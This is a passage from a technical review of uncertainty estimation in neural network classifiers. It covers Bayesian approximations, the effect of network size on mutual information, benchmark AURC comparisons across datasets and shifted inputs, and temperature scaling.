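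$$p(\tilde y \mid D) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} p(\Theta^{(j)} \mid D)\; p(\tilde y \mid D, \Theta^{(j)})$$

Each term on the right is a Gaussian that ordinary Bayesian linear regression provides. Each candidate's weight depends on how well it explains the training data.

Candidate networks that fitted the data equally well could give clearly different predictions, so the average of their predictions often had several peaks. A method that keeps only one of these networks would underestimate the uncertainty. This supports the view that approximations around a single solution are too narrow.

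Fisher and Marzouk then built a list of candidates that all fit the training data equally well, and increased the input size, the network width and the number of training examples in proportion. The predictions did not become more certain as the training set grew. Fisher and Marzouk conclude that the full Bayesian prediction "may be poorly calibrated", but the fault they found is too much uncertainty, not overconfidence. They also note that model classes that are too restrictive can become "confidently wrong" as data accumulates, because no model in the class fits the truth.

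The experiments mostly used two-layer regression networks with artificial data, and the list of candidates strongly influenced the results. These results support the HMC finding of underconfidence on clean images but do not show how large the effect is in an image classifier.

Exact inference doesn't guarantee that functions in the posterior will disagree on unfamiliar inputs either. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) gives a simple example in which a model has only two candidate functions, which differ everywhere, and the data come from one of them. A few observations rule out the other function, so the posterior is certain about every input, however far from the data.

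They also computed exact posteriors for infinitely wide networks, where Bayesian inference reduces to inference with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. For common architectures, the uncertainty did not follow the layout of the training data well. HMC on finite networks gave similar patterns. The experiments used low-dimensional regression problems, but the results suggest that the choice of architecture and prior limits how good the uncertainty estimates can be, even with a perfect sampler.

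### Mutual information in larger networks

Fellaji and Pennerath found that samples from larger networks can disagree less than samples from smaller ones. This is unexpected, because a network with more weights can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks, and dropout networks with a rate of 0.5, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, mutual information, which measures this disagreement, fell as the networks grew wider. On CIFAR-10 it was low for large networks trained on few images, where it should have been highest. Accuracy did not drop for the larger networks, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the pattern.

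Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers a possible explanation. If each sample is itself the average of $M$ networks, the samples differ less than the individual networks do, and they converge on the same prediction as $M$ grows. Kirsch confirmed this by dividing 24 CIFAR-10 networks into groups and treating each group's average as one sample. Mutual information shrank as the groups grew.

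If each of many samples were the average of ten networks like those in the second row of the five-sample table, the variance of the samples' probabilities would fall from 0.11 to about 0.011, and mutual information would fall from 0.26 to roughly 0.02. The overall average would still be 0.65 and the predictive entropy 0.64, but almost all of that entropy would now be average entropy of the samples. A tester who looked only at mutual information would mistake this error for a safe prediction, though confidence and predictive entropy would still flag it.

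Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network works like such an average internally. To test this, he extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide MNIST network by learning which weights to switch off. Their mutual information came close to that of ten separately trained wide networks. He states that this result is consistent with the hypothesis but does not prove it. If wide networks agree for some other reason and each is confident, their predictive entropy will also be low.

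A network with low mutual information can still rank inputs well. In Kirsch's MNIST experiment, wider networks had lower mutual information but were slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing. Mutual information values are therefore hard to compare between networks of different sizes, and a threshold chosen for a small network could accept far too many errors from a large one.

### What the theorem on ReLU networks covers

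Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved a result about inputs far from the training data, which is not a guarantee about test errors. Hein and colleagues had earlier proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as one scales almost any input by a growing factor $\delta$.

Kristiadi and colleagues studied two-class networks with a Gaussian distribution over the weights. In the simplest version only the last layer is uncertain, with mean weights $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The approximation used above for a Gaussian logit gives

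$$z(x) = \frac{\mu^\top \phi(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi(x)^\top \Sigma\,\phi(x)}}$$

and the confidence is $\sigma(|z(x)|)$. As $\delta$ grows, the features $\phi$ eventually grow in proportion to it. The numerator and the denominator then grow at the same rate, so their ratio levels off. In the limit, the confidence is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

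where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction in which the weights are most certain. Kristiadi and colleagues prove a similar bound for a Gaussian over all layers.

This bound is below 1 but can be very close to it. Suppose a model has one feature, whose weight has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. For $\phi = 1$, a standard network has a confidence of 0.95 and the Bayesian version 0.93. For $\phi = 10$, the standard network's confidence is 1 to twelve decimal places, while the Bayesian version's is 0.991, just under its limit of 0.992. This limit would not help a system that accepts every prediction with confidence above 0.99.

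The experiments show the same range of outcomes. Kristiadi and colleagues scaled random noise images by a factor of 2,000 and measured the mean confidence of several Laplace approximations on them. The networks had more than two classes, so the theorem did not strictly apply.

| Training set | Method | Mean confidence, ordinary test images (%) | Mean confidence, scaled noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
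| CIFAR-10 | Standard network | 97.1 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Laplace, last layer | 92.8 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Laplace, all layers | 86.5 | 61.8 |
| MNIST | Standard network | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| MNIST | Laplace, last layer | 98.4 | 99.9 |
| MNIST | Laplace, all layers | 92.9 | 55.6 |

On CIFAR-10 the last-layer method cut the confidence on noise from 98.7% to 17.4%, but on MNIST it had almost no effect. A larger prior variance lowers the confidence everywhere, and Kristiadi and colleagues warn that too large a value makes predictions on ordinary images underconfident. They chose the variance by rewarding both a good likelihood on validation images and high entropy on noise.

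Misclassified test images are usually close to the training data. A shirt that looks like a coat has features close to those of many training coats, so its variance term $\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi$ can be as small as that of a correctly classified coat. If the two images have the same variance term and mean logit, the formula gives them the same confidence. Kristiadi and colleagues note that confidence remains high on real data points, where $\delta = 1$. The two-class approximation leaves every predicted class unchanged, so it corrects no errors. It can make an error easier to find only if the variance term is larger for that image than for correct predictions with a similar logit.

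## Benchmark results across datasets, architectures and shifted inputs

An AURC of 0.014 is poor for a network on CIFAR-10 but good for one on CIFAR-100. To judge a score, a tester needs to know what similar networks achieve on the same images and how much of any difference comes from accuracy alone. Lower AURC is better. The values below are in thousandths, so 0.014 appears as 14.

### Placing a network against published scores

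Two reference values follow from the error rate $e$. A random ranking has an expected AURC of $e$. With a perfect ranking, the selective risk is 0 until the coverage reaches $1-e$, and then it rises because only errors remain to be accepted. The area is then

$$\int_{1-e}^{1}\frac{c-(1-e)}{c}\,dc = e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$$

The relative AURC described earlier shows where a score falls between these values, from 0 for a perfect ranking to 1 for a random one. The table applies it to networks from FD-Shifts, the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues. The accuracies and AURCs come from the benchmark, and the other columns follow from the accuracies. "CNN" means small convolutional networks such as VGG-13 and ResNet-50, and "ViT" means a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

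| Network and test set | Accuracy (%) | AURC, random ranking | AURC, published | AURC, perfect ranking | Relative AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 94.35 | 56.5 | 5.62 | 1.6 | 0.07 |
| CNN, SVHN | 96.09 | 39.1 | 4.85 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| CNN, CAMELYON | 93.99 | 60.1 | 10.1 | 1.8 | 0.14 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 98.76 | 12.4 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| ViT, BREEDS | 97.92 | 20.8 | 1.89 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
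| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 91.62 | 83.8 | 14.2 | 3.6 | 0.13 |

On CIFAR-10 the transformer's AURC is about a sixth of the convolutional network's, but the two have the same relative AURC, so the transformer's advantage comes from making fewer errors, not from ranking them better. On CAMELYON, a dataset of microscope images of tissue with or without tumour cells, the convolutional network is almost as accurate as on CIFAR-10, but its AURC is nearly twice as high, so its ranking is worse.

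Suppose a tester's CIFAR-10 network has an accuracy of 95% and an AURC of 12. Its relative AURC is 0.22, three times that of the published networks, even though it is more accurate than the convolutional one. That is a good reason to look at its most confident errors, but finding out how many there are still requires a count against the calibrated reference. The comparison assumes that all the AURCs were computed in the same way from 64-bit logits.

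### Softmax confidence and dropout on ordinary test images

Jaeger and colleagues compared 12 confidence scores on the convolutional networks and nine on the transformer. Softmax confidence, predictive entropy and the largest logit need only one pass through a standard network. Others, including average entropy and mutual information, come from Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes. ConfidNet, DeepGamblers and a method by DeVries and Taylor learn a confidence score during training. The last score, used only with the transformer, measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes.

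Besides CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CAMELYON, the benchmark includes iWildCam (camera-trap photographs of animals) and BREEDS (ImageNet images sorted into 13 broad classes). Most results are averages over five training runs. The table compares softmax confidence from a single pass with the confidence of the dropout average.

| Ordinary test images | CNN, softmax | CNN, dropout | ViT, softmax | ViT, dropout |
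|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.02 | 3.70 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 7.79 | 1.89 | 1.54 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 6.93 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 86.1 | 113 |

Dropout lowered AURC in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was the transformer on iWildCam, where dropout raised AURC from 86.1 to 113. The reductions were usually small and came partly from better accuracy, because averaging also changes the predicted classes.

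Jaeger and colleagues' main finding is that no published method beats softmax confidence across a realistic range of failures. They count the dropout average as a softmax baseline, so this is evidence against the learned scores, not against dropout. The learned scores did well on some datasets and badly on others. On CAMELYON, DeepGamblers had an AURC of 4.08, compared with 6.93 for dropout (lower is better). On iWildCam, DeepGamblers had 101 and ConfidNet had 143, compared with 62.3 for plain softmax confidence.

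Mitros and Mac Namee's earlier results also depended heavily on the network. On CIFAR-10, dropout reduced the calibration error of a VGG16 from 6.8% to 4.2%, but raised that of a WideResNet from 2.0% to 2.6%, even though the WideResNet became more accurate. SWAG halved the WideResNet's calibration error to 1.0%, but raised a PreResNet's from 3.1% to 4.9%. These calibration figures don't show whether any of the methods made misclassifications easier to detect.

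### 523 ImageNet classifiers

Galil and colleagues used softmax confidence to score 523 pretrained classifiers from two public repositories. Using pretrained networks let them cover far more architectures than FD-Shifts, but they could isolate the effect of a training method only where the repositories held a matched pair of networks.

The networks differed widely. ViT-L/16-384, a large vision transformer, had the best AUROC, 88.5, and EfficientNet-V2-XL, a convolutional network, had the worst. One vision transformer was 99% accurate on the 47% of images it was most confident about, and 95% accurate on the top 80%. If these shares refer to the full validation set of 50,000 images, the network made about 235 errors on its most confident 23,500 images. No network other than a vision transformer was 99% accurate on more than its most confident 30% of images.

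EfficientNet-V2-XL did not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage. Wrong ImageNet labels cannot fully explain this, because the best transformers reached 99% against the same labels.

Not all vision transformers scored this well. Those from several other training recipes had unremarkable scores, including some trained on similar amounts of data. Some vision transformers with no pretraining ranked their errors very well. Plex L is a large transformer that its designers pretrained on 4 billion images with reliable uncertainty as a goal. Its AUROC of 87.7 was lower than that of 18 other transformers in the study, including two small models with 22 and 36 million weights. Galil and colleagues found no clear explanation in the training settings.

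Knowledge distillation, which trains a network to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher network, helped most consistently. In pairs of networks with the same architecture and otherwise identical training, it improved AUROC and calibration more than adversarial training, pretraining on a larger dataset or semi-supervised training did. It helped even when the teacher's scores were much worse than those its student reached. In one set of experiments, students that were pruned copies of their teachers still scored better than the teachers. The teacher's probabilities are softer than one-hot labels, so distillation may limit the growth of the logits as label smoothing does, but Galil and colleagues leave the cause open.

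A network with good ranking was not always well calibrated. Across all 523 networks, the rank correlation between AUROC and calibration error was −0.44, so ranking and calibration tended to improve together. The correlation was −0.74 among 33 ResNets but +0.76 among 28 networks of the XCiT transformer family, where networks with better ranking tended to have worse calibration. The best version of CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, had a calibration error of 1.3%, lower than 96% of the other models.

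Monte Carlo dropout lowered AUROC consistently here, which seems to contradict FD-Shifts. The two studies made different comparisons, though. Galil and colleagues compared the *entropy* of 30 dropout passes with the *softmax confidence* of a single pass, so two things changed at once. The FD-Shifts results for the convolutional network on CIFAR-100 separate them:

| CIFAR-100, CNN | Softmax confidence | Predictive entropy |
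|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| Dropout average | 67.0 | 72.4 |

Dropout helped with either score, but comparing only the dropout entropy (72.4) with the single-pass confidence (70.2) would have made it look harmful. The same kind of comparison may have made dropout look harmful on ImageNet, but this is uncertain because entropy was no worse than confidence on several other FD-Shifts datasets. The pretrained networks also used the dropout rates chosen for training, which may be poorly suited to uncertainty estimation.

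### Corrupted images and images from new sources

Besides the easier case of test images from the same source as the training images, Jaeger and colleagues tested on images that keep the original classes but differ in other ways. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. The iWildCam test images came from camera sites absent from training, the CAMELYON images from other hospitals, and the BREEDS images from other sub-types of the same 13 classes. In a second CIFAR-100 test, they trained on the dataset's broad classes and held out one narrow class from each for testing.

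| Shifted test images | CNN, softmax | CNN, dropout | ViT, softmax | ViT, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 9.77 | 18.2 |
| CIFAR-100, held-out sub-types | 230 | 217 | 70.0 | 76.3 |
| BREEDS, held-out sub-types | 175 | 173 | 105 | 108 |
| iWildCam, new camera sites | 69.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 145 |
| CAMELYON, new hospitals | 143 | 151 | 62.5 | **304** |

Dropout still helped the convolutional networks, except on CAMELYON, but it hurt the transformer in every row. The worst case was CAMELYON, where dropout gave a lower AURC on ordinary images (0.05 against 0.09) but an AURC almost five times as high as without it on images from new hospitals. Someone who tested only on images from the original hospitals would have chosen dropout.

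An AURC of 304 means that, averaged over all coverages, about 30% of the accepted predictions were wrong. A random ranking has an AURC equal to the error rate, so either the network misclassified at least 30% of these two-class images or its ranking was worse than random. The other dropout scores did no better, with AURCs between 304 and 350, which suggests that the problem lies in the averaged predictions rather than in how they were scored. Jaeger and colleagues do not explain the collapse, but they report high variation between runs on CAMELYON, for which they trained the convolutional networks ten times instead of five.

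*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared seven methods as test data moved away from the training data: a standard network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference, ensembles of ten networks, and two versions that need less computation because they apply variational inference or dropout only at the last layer. All seven were tested on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer ResNet, and all but full variational inference on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The shifted images came from 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths.

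Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption grew, and good calibration on ordinary images did not predict good calibration on corrupted ones. Ensembles were best on most measures, and five members gave most of the benefit of 50. Their extra parameters alone do not explain this, because doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement at medium or strong corruption. Dropout came next, and the two last-layer methods did worse than the standard network on shifted data. Similarly, in a 2026 experiment in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, five classification heads on one shared set of features detected errors little better than a single head (average AUROC 0.854 against 0.851), because the heads share the errors that those features cause.

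The ranking of the methods on MNIST was quite different. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits, but it had the best scores by a wide margin once the digits were strongly rotated or moved sideways. Ovadia and colleagues found that it was less confident in general and made far fewer high-confidence errors. It was still promising on CIFAR-10, but they could not get it to work well on ImageNet or with text networks. They warn against using MNIST, which many papers on Bayesian networks rely on, to infer how methods rank elsewhere.

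Krishnan and Tickoo did train a mean-field variational network on ImageNet a year later, but neither FD-Shifts nor the study of 523 classifiers includes variational inference or the Laplace approximation. Dropout is the only Bayesian approximation with results across that many datasets and architectures, and the evidence on how well variational networks rank their errors comes mostly from smaller comparisons such as the retinal benchmark.

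### Classes missing from training

Every prediction is wrong for an image that belongs to none of the classifier's classes. Jaeger and colleagues tested this case by mixing the test set with images from another dataset or from held-out classes. They excluded errors on familiar classes, so only accepted unfamiliar images counted as failures.

Scores designed for unfamiliar images had an advantage mostly when those images were very different from the training images. With a CIFAR-100 network and images from TinyImageNet, the largest logit had an AURC of 270, against 321 for softmax confidence (lower is better). On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, it was worse than softmax confidence, at 87.6 against 70.2. With the transformer, the feature-distance score was similarly best at rejecting unseen digits on SVHN (124 against 147 for softmax confidence) but much worse than softmax confidence on ordinary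 iWildCam images (188 against 86.1).

Mutual information did not have the advantage on unseen classes expected from theory. When a CIFAR-10 network was given SVHN digits, mutual information had an AURC of 453, worse than the 429 for the average entropy of the samples.

AURC values from such mixtures are hard to compare across datasets. Softmax confidence has an AURC of 429 for the convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with SVHN as the unseen set, and 55.1 when the two datasets are swapped. Most of the difference comes from the number of images. SVHN has 26,032 test images and CIFAR-10 has 10,000, so if the mixture contains all of them, about 73% of the images are failures in the first case and 29% in the second. Even a perfect ranking would then have an AURC of about 382 and 45, respectively, and the relative AURC is about 0.13 and 0.04. The SVHN network separates the unfamiliar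 images better, but the difference is much smaller than the gap between the raw values.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tests misclassified and unfamiliar images together, which is closer to what a system encounters in use. It accepts a prediction only if both the softmax confidence and a score for detecting unfamiliar images pass their thresholds. Unfamiliar images are "near" if they resemble the training data, such as CIFAR-10 images for a network trained on CIFAR-100, and "far" if they do not, such as handwritten digits.

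| Mixed test set | Softmax confidence alone | Softmax confidence with the best second score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and near images | 202.6 | 196.5 |
| CIFAR-100 and far images | 368.1 | 313.1 |
| ImageNet and near images | 241.4 | 226.2 |
| ImageNet and far images | 98.2 | 77.3 |

The second score helped much more with far images than with near ones. Softmax confidence alone was competitive with the other single scores, especially on ImageNet. However, the comparison is biased toward the double method. At each coverage, Li and colleagues report the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test set, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. The right-hand column also shows only the best of many second scores, chosen after seeing the results.

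In a fairer test, the thresholds were chosen with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data and then applied to a mixture of CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits. The F1 score, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are correct with the share of familiar images that the system accepts and classifies correctly, was 26.0 with two thresholds, 24.4 with softmax confidence alone and 24.9 with the second score alone. Thresholds chosen on the test mixture itself would have given 31.9, 27.2 and 30.3, respectively. Using both scores was still better than using one, but choosing the thresholds on different data lowered F1 by more than the second score raised it.

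A training method can also improve the detection of unfamiliar images but worsen the detection of errors. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, slightly raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 and made handwritten digits easier to detect as unfamiliar. But it worsened the ranking of errors on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, which tests on unfamiliar images alone would not have shown.

### Images altered by an attacker

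An adversarial attack makes a tiny, often invisible change to an image, chosen to cause a wrong prediction. Adversarial training adds such images to the training data, which makes the attacks less likely to succeed. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested whether adversarial training also makes the remaining errors easier to detect. They trained seven kinds of adversarially trained network under identical conditions, three times each, and tested them on CIFAR images that were clean, corrupted or attacked. The attack, AutoAttack, could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range.

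The table shows four of the methods on CIFAR-10 with a large convolutional network and basic data augmentation. AUGRC is in hundredths. The last column gives the AUGRC of a perfect ranking, which is half the squared error rate.

| Training method | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, attacked (%) | AUGRC, attacked | AUGRC of a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT, standard adversarial training | 85.1 | 51.6 | 12.3 | 11.7 |
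| AT-AWP | 85.3 | 53.6 | 11.6 | 10.8 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0 | 56.2 | 11.3 | 9.6 |
| EV-AT, a Dirichlet network | 88.2 | 55.4 | 10.7 | 10.0 |

IKL-AT has the highest accuracy under attack, 2.6 points above AT-AWP. But its AUGRC is 1.7 above the best possible value, compared with 0.9 for AT-AWP, so more of IKL-AT's errors have lower uncertainty than correct predictions. EV-AT combines high accuracy with a good ranking of predictions by uncertainty, and it also had the lowest AUGRC with the other three kinds of augmentation. Only Sournac and colleagues, who designed EV-AT, took part in that comparison.

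With AugMix, a different augmentation, three strong existing methods could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked images if the error rate had to stay at 5%. IKL-AT could accept 23%. Its accuracy on these images was 55.4%, so with a perfect ranking it could have accepted 58%. The formula that links AUGRC to accuracy and AUROC gives IKL-AT an AUROC of about 0.9 on attacked images, provided that the accuracy and the AUGRC cover the same predictions. The ranking is therefore reasonable on average, which doesn't support so strong a conclusion as that of Sournac and colleagues, who write that under attack "uncertainty no longer separates correct from incorrect predictions." But almost half of the predictions are wrong, so a modest share of badly ranked errors is enough to break a 5% limit.

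Networks without adversarial training do much worse. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* attacks 14 ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with changes of up to 2/255. Softmax confidence separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.37. This is below 0.5 because the attacked images usually had higher confidence, so a confidence threshold would tend to accept them before the clean ones. Checking whether the prediction survived mild changes to the image worked better, with an AUROC of 0.83. An attacker who knows about this check can evade it, although far fewer of the attacks then succeed.

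### Medical images

The same paper also compared four datasets using the same four pretrained networks, with only the last layer trained separately for each dataset. This makes the datasets easier to compare than in most studies.

| Dataset | AUROC, softmax confidence | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10, photographs of objects and animals | 0.950 | 4 |
| Intel-Scene, landscapes and streets | 0.892 | 14 |
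| CIFAR-10 | 0.883 | 29 |
| OCTMNIST, retinal scans | 0.778 | 174 |

The networks were only about 63% accurate on the retinal scans, but this explains only part of the high AURC, because the relative AURC is also higher there (about 0.33, against 0.15 on CIFAR-10). One cause is that the class proportions differ between the training and test data. In the official training set, 47% of the scans are normal and only 8% show drusen (deposits under the retina), while the test set contains the four classes in equal numbers. A network that learned the training proportions will predict "normal" too often and with too much confidence. Correcting for the proportions closed about 40% of the gap between the networks' accuracy and the stability of their predictions. Retraining all layers on retinal scans did not remove the gap, so part of the problem remains unexplained.

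In the Pap smear study by Albzour and Lam, the average of two networks halved the AURC but missed 14 abnormal cells, while the better single network missed 10. AURC does not reflect this difference because it counts every error equally. The dataset is also unlike a screening programme because 675 of its 917 cells are abnormal, while the great majority of slides in real screening are normal. A threshold chosen on this dataset could therefore give a very different error rate in a clinic.

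### Text, advertising and 3D reconstruction

The best evidence outside images is older and comes from Ovadia and colleagues, who trained a text network to sort newsgroup messages into ten topics and tested it on a mixture that included messages from ten other topics. Ensembles again gave the best accuracy at a given confidence, while the two last-layer methods made more high-confidence errors than the standard network. They also tested click prediction on a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, randomly replacing a growing share of the category values to imitate changing data. Ensembles were best at most levels of replacement, but dropout gave better probabilities once the share passed 60%. Variational inference did so badly that they left it out of the results.

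Confident failures also occur in models that aren't classifiers. VGGT is a network that computes camera positions and 3D geometry from several photographs of a scene. In *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, Srinivasan and Nordström (2026) tested it on 903 deliberately difficult pairs of photographs, such as an aerial view and a ground view of the same gate. They counted a pair as a failure if the predicted cameras misplaced matching points by a median of more than 50 pixels. VGGT failed on 35% of the pairs.

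VGGT gives a confidence for each 3D point but none for the camera positions. Using the point confidence to detect failures gave an AUROC of 79.7%, and VGGT still failed on 12.2% of the half of the pairs with the highest confidence. A second reconstruction model, π³, failed on 27% of its most confident half, and its confidence detected failures barely better than chance (AUROC 52.8%). Both models' confidence measures certainty about each point, and a network can locate points well in each photograph while placing the two cameras wrongly. The test set exaggerates how often the models fail, since VGGT failed on only 1.7% of pairs in a collection of ordinary tourist photographs, though by a different criterion.

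Srinivasan and Nordström trained a simple classifier on VGGT's internal features, and it detected failures with an AUROC of 93.5%. On the most confident half of the pairs, it reached 90.0%, against 69.9% for VGGT's own confidence. So the features contained information about failures that VGGT's output left out. This is encouraging for anyone who can collect labelled failures. However, VGGT's confidence had a different purpose, and the gap may be smaller for a classifier whose confidence refers directly to its answer.

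### Why the datasets disagree

Accuracy explains the largest differences in AURC, and the relative AURC removes most of accuracy's effect. The number of classes affects AURC less directly, because more classes usually mean lower accuracy and also let entropy differ more from confidence. On CIFAR-100, the choice between entropy and confidence changed the AURC from 70.2 to 77.0, but on iWildCam, which has more classes, the two scores gave nearly equal AURCs (62.3 and 62.7). A tester can't predict from the number of classes which score will do better, and should compute both.

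Wrong test labels affect these rankings less than expected from their number. Northcutt and colleagues found 585 wrong labels among the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images, on which the FD-Shifts transformer made about 838 errors. If 585 errors were spread evenly across the ranking, they would add 58.5 to the AURC. The transformer's AURC is only 14.2, so at most about 142 of its errors can be spread evenly. For most of the wrongly labelled images, it must therefore have either had low confidence or repeated the wrong label. But on CIFAR-10, 54 wrong labels could add up to 5.4 to an AURC, which is almost the convolutional network's whole score. Checking the labels of that network's most confident errors could therefore change the result considerably.

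Pretraining is the hardest factor to judge. In FD-Shifts the pretrained transformer had a lower AURC than the convolutional networks on every dataset except iWildCam. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that ImageNet features may not suit camera-trap pictures, but they find it odd that the same features suit tissue images, which look even less like ImageNet. BREEDS consists of ImageNet photographs, and the transformer was pretrained on ImageNet, so the "unseen" sub-types were probably not new to it. Its AURC of 105 on them, against 175 for the convolutional network, may overstate how well it would handle animals or objects absent from its pretraining data. A tester should check whether the pretraining data already contained the shift before relying on a published score for shifted images.

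## Reducing confident errors and checking the result

Lowering the confidence of every prediction helps if a network's logits have grown too large, but it does little to make errors easier to find. To do that, a remedy must prevent errors or lower their confidence more than it lowers the confidence of correct predictions. The right remedy depends on the cause, so a tester should first check for growing logits, wrong labels and misleading features.

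### Five causes of a poor ranking

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot compare a classifier that abstains with one that ranks its predictions perfectly. The gap $\Delta(c)$ is the accuracy of the perfect ranking at coverage $c$ minus the actual accuracy on the accepted inputs. For example, with a perfect ranking, a network with 90% accuracy could accept 80% of its inputs without errors. If 4% of the predictions accepted under its actual ranking are wrong, the gap is 0.04. The average gap over all coverages is the excess AURC.

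Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by the sum of five terms:

$$\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{noise}} + \varepsilon_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{data}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$$

| Term | Meaning | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | The input does not determine the label | Several labels per image, removal of wrong labels, training losses that tolerate noise |
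| Limited model | The model misses the most probable class | A larger or pretrained network, distillation, data augmentation |
| Ranking error | Confidence puts some errors above correct predictions | Ensembles, trained error detectors, scores from internal features |
| Finite data | Thresholds and error rates come from a small sample | More validation and test images |
| Shift and training faults | Inputs in use differ from training inputs, or training stopped at a poor solution | Labelled data from the new source, reweighted training data, better learning-rate schedules |

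Growing logits are missing from the table because they mainly change the scale of the confidences, not their order.

In experiments, larger networks came closer to the perfect ranking on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars. A CIFAR-10 network fell further below it on images that human labellers disagreed about more, and stronger shifts in the data also widened the gap. The data term shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many images. If a tester sets a threshold for 80% coverage on 250 images, the actual coverage has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 1,000 images.

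The five terms are more useful as a checklist than as an exact breakdown of the gap. The published formula for the model term gives zero whenever a two-class network predicts class 1, even if that prediction is usually wrong. Suppose every input has a 10% chance of being class 1 and the network always predicts class 1. At 10% coverage the gap is 0.9, but the noise, model and ranking terms add up to only 0.1, so the bound fails. The bound holds if the model term instead measures how much less probable the predicted class is than the most probable one. The noise and model terms then add up to the whole error rate on accepted inputs. Ranking affects that error rate by determining which inputs the system accepts, so it is not a separate part of the gap.

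To test for ranking error directly, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network on a classifier's internal features to predict whether each answer was wrong. If this detector does better than the classifier's own confidence, the features contain information that the confidence misses. On CIFAR-10, the detector's advantage hardly grew during training. On CIFAR-100, it grew substantially for ordinary softmax confidence, with or without temperature scaling, but stayed small for ensembles. Rabanser and Papernot compared squared errors, which also reward better calibration, so comparing AUROCs would be a better test of ranking alone.

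### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling adjusts a trained network with one number, $T$:

1. Compute the logits for labelled images that the network did not train on and that are not in the test set.
2. Find the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood when all logits are divided by it. A simple search is enough. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), for example, tries 311 values between 0.1 and 50 on a few hundred questions.
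3. Divide the logits of every new input by $T$ before the softmax.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted classes or the accuracy. If $T$ is above 1, it lowers the confidence of every prediction, whether right or wrong. The fitted temperatures can be large. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate content, reports values from 2.7 to 9.0 for general-purpose models. With two classes, a temperature of 9.0 lowers a confidence of 0.9999 to 0.74.

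If the earlier model with 1,000 predictions has two classes, the best temperature for those predictions is about 1.28.

| Predictions | Confidence before | Confidence after | Expected errors before | Expected errors after | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.973 | 8 | 22 | 24 |
| 150 | 0.80 | 0.747 | 30 | 38 | 30 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

After scaling, the number of errors in the top group is close to what a calibrated model would make. No error has a confidence of 0.99 any more, but the same 24 errors are still among the 800 most confident predictions. The middle group has become underconfident, because one temperature cannot fit both groups.

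A system with a fixed threshold will refer more inputs after scaling, which may be what its users need. But with two classes, they could get the same result by raising the threshold. For example, dividing the logits by 2.5 and accepting confidences above 0.80 accepts the same inputs as using the original logits with a threshold of 0.97. Scaling is most useful when people read the confidence as a probability.

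### Does temperature scaling change the ranking?

Researchers have found that calibration can improve error detection, worsen it or leave it largely unchanged. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised the AUROC of most of their 523 ImageNet classifiers. Zhu and colleagues concluded in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) that calibration methods can make errors harder to detect. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration on CIFAR-100 but left excess AURC largely unchanged.

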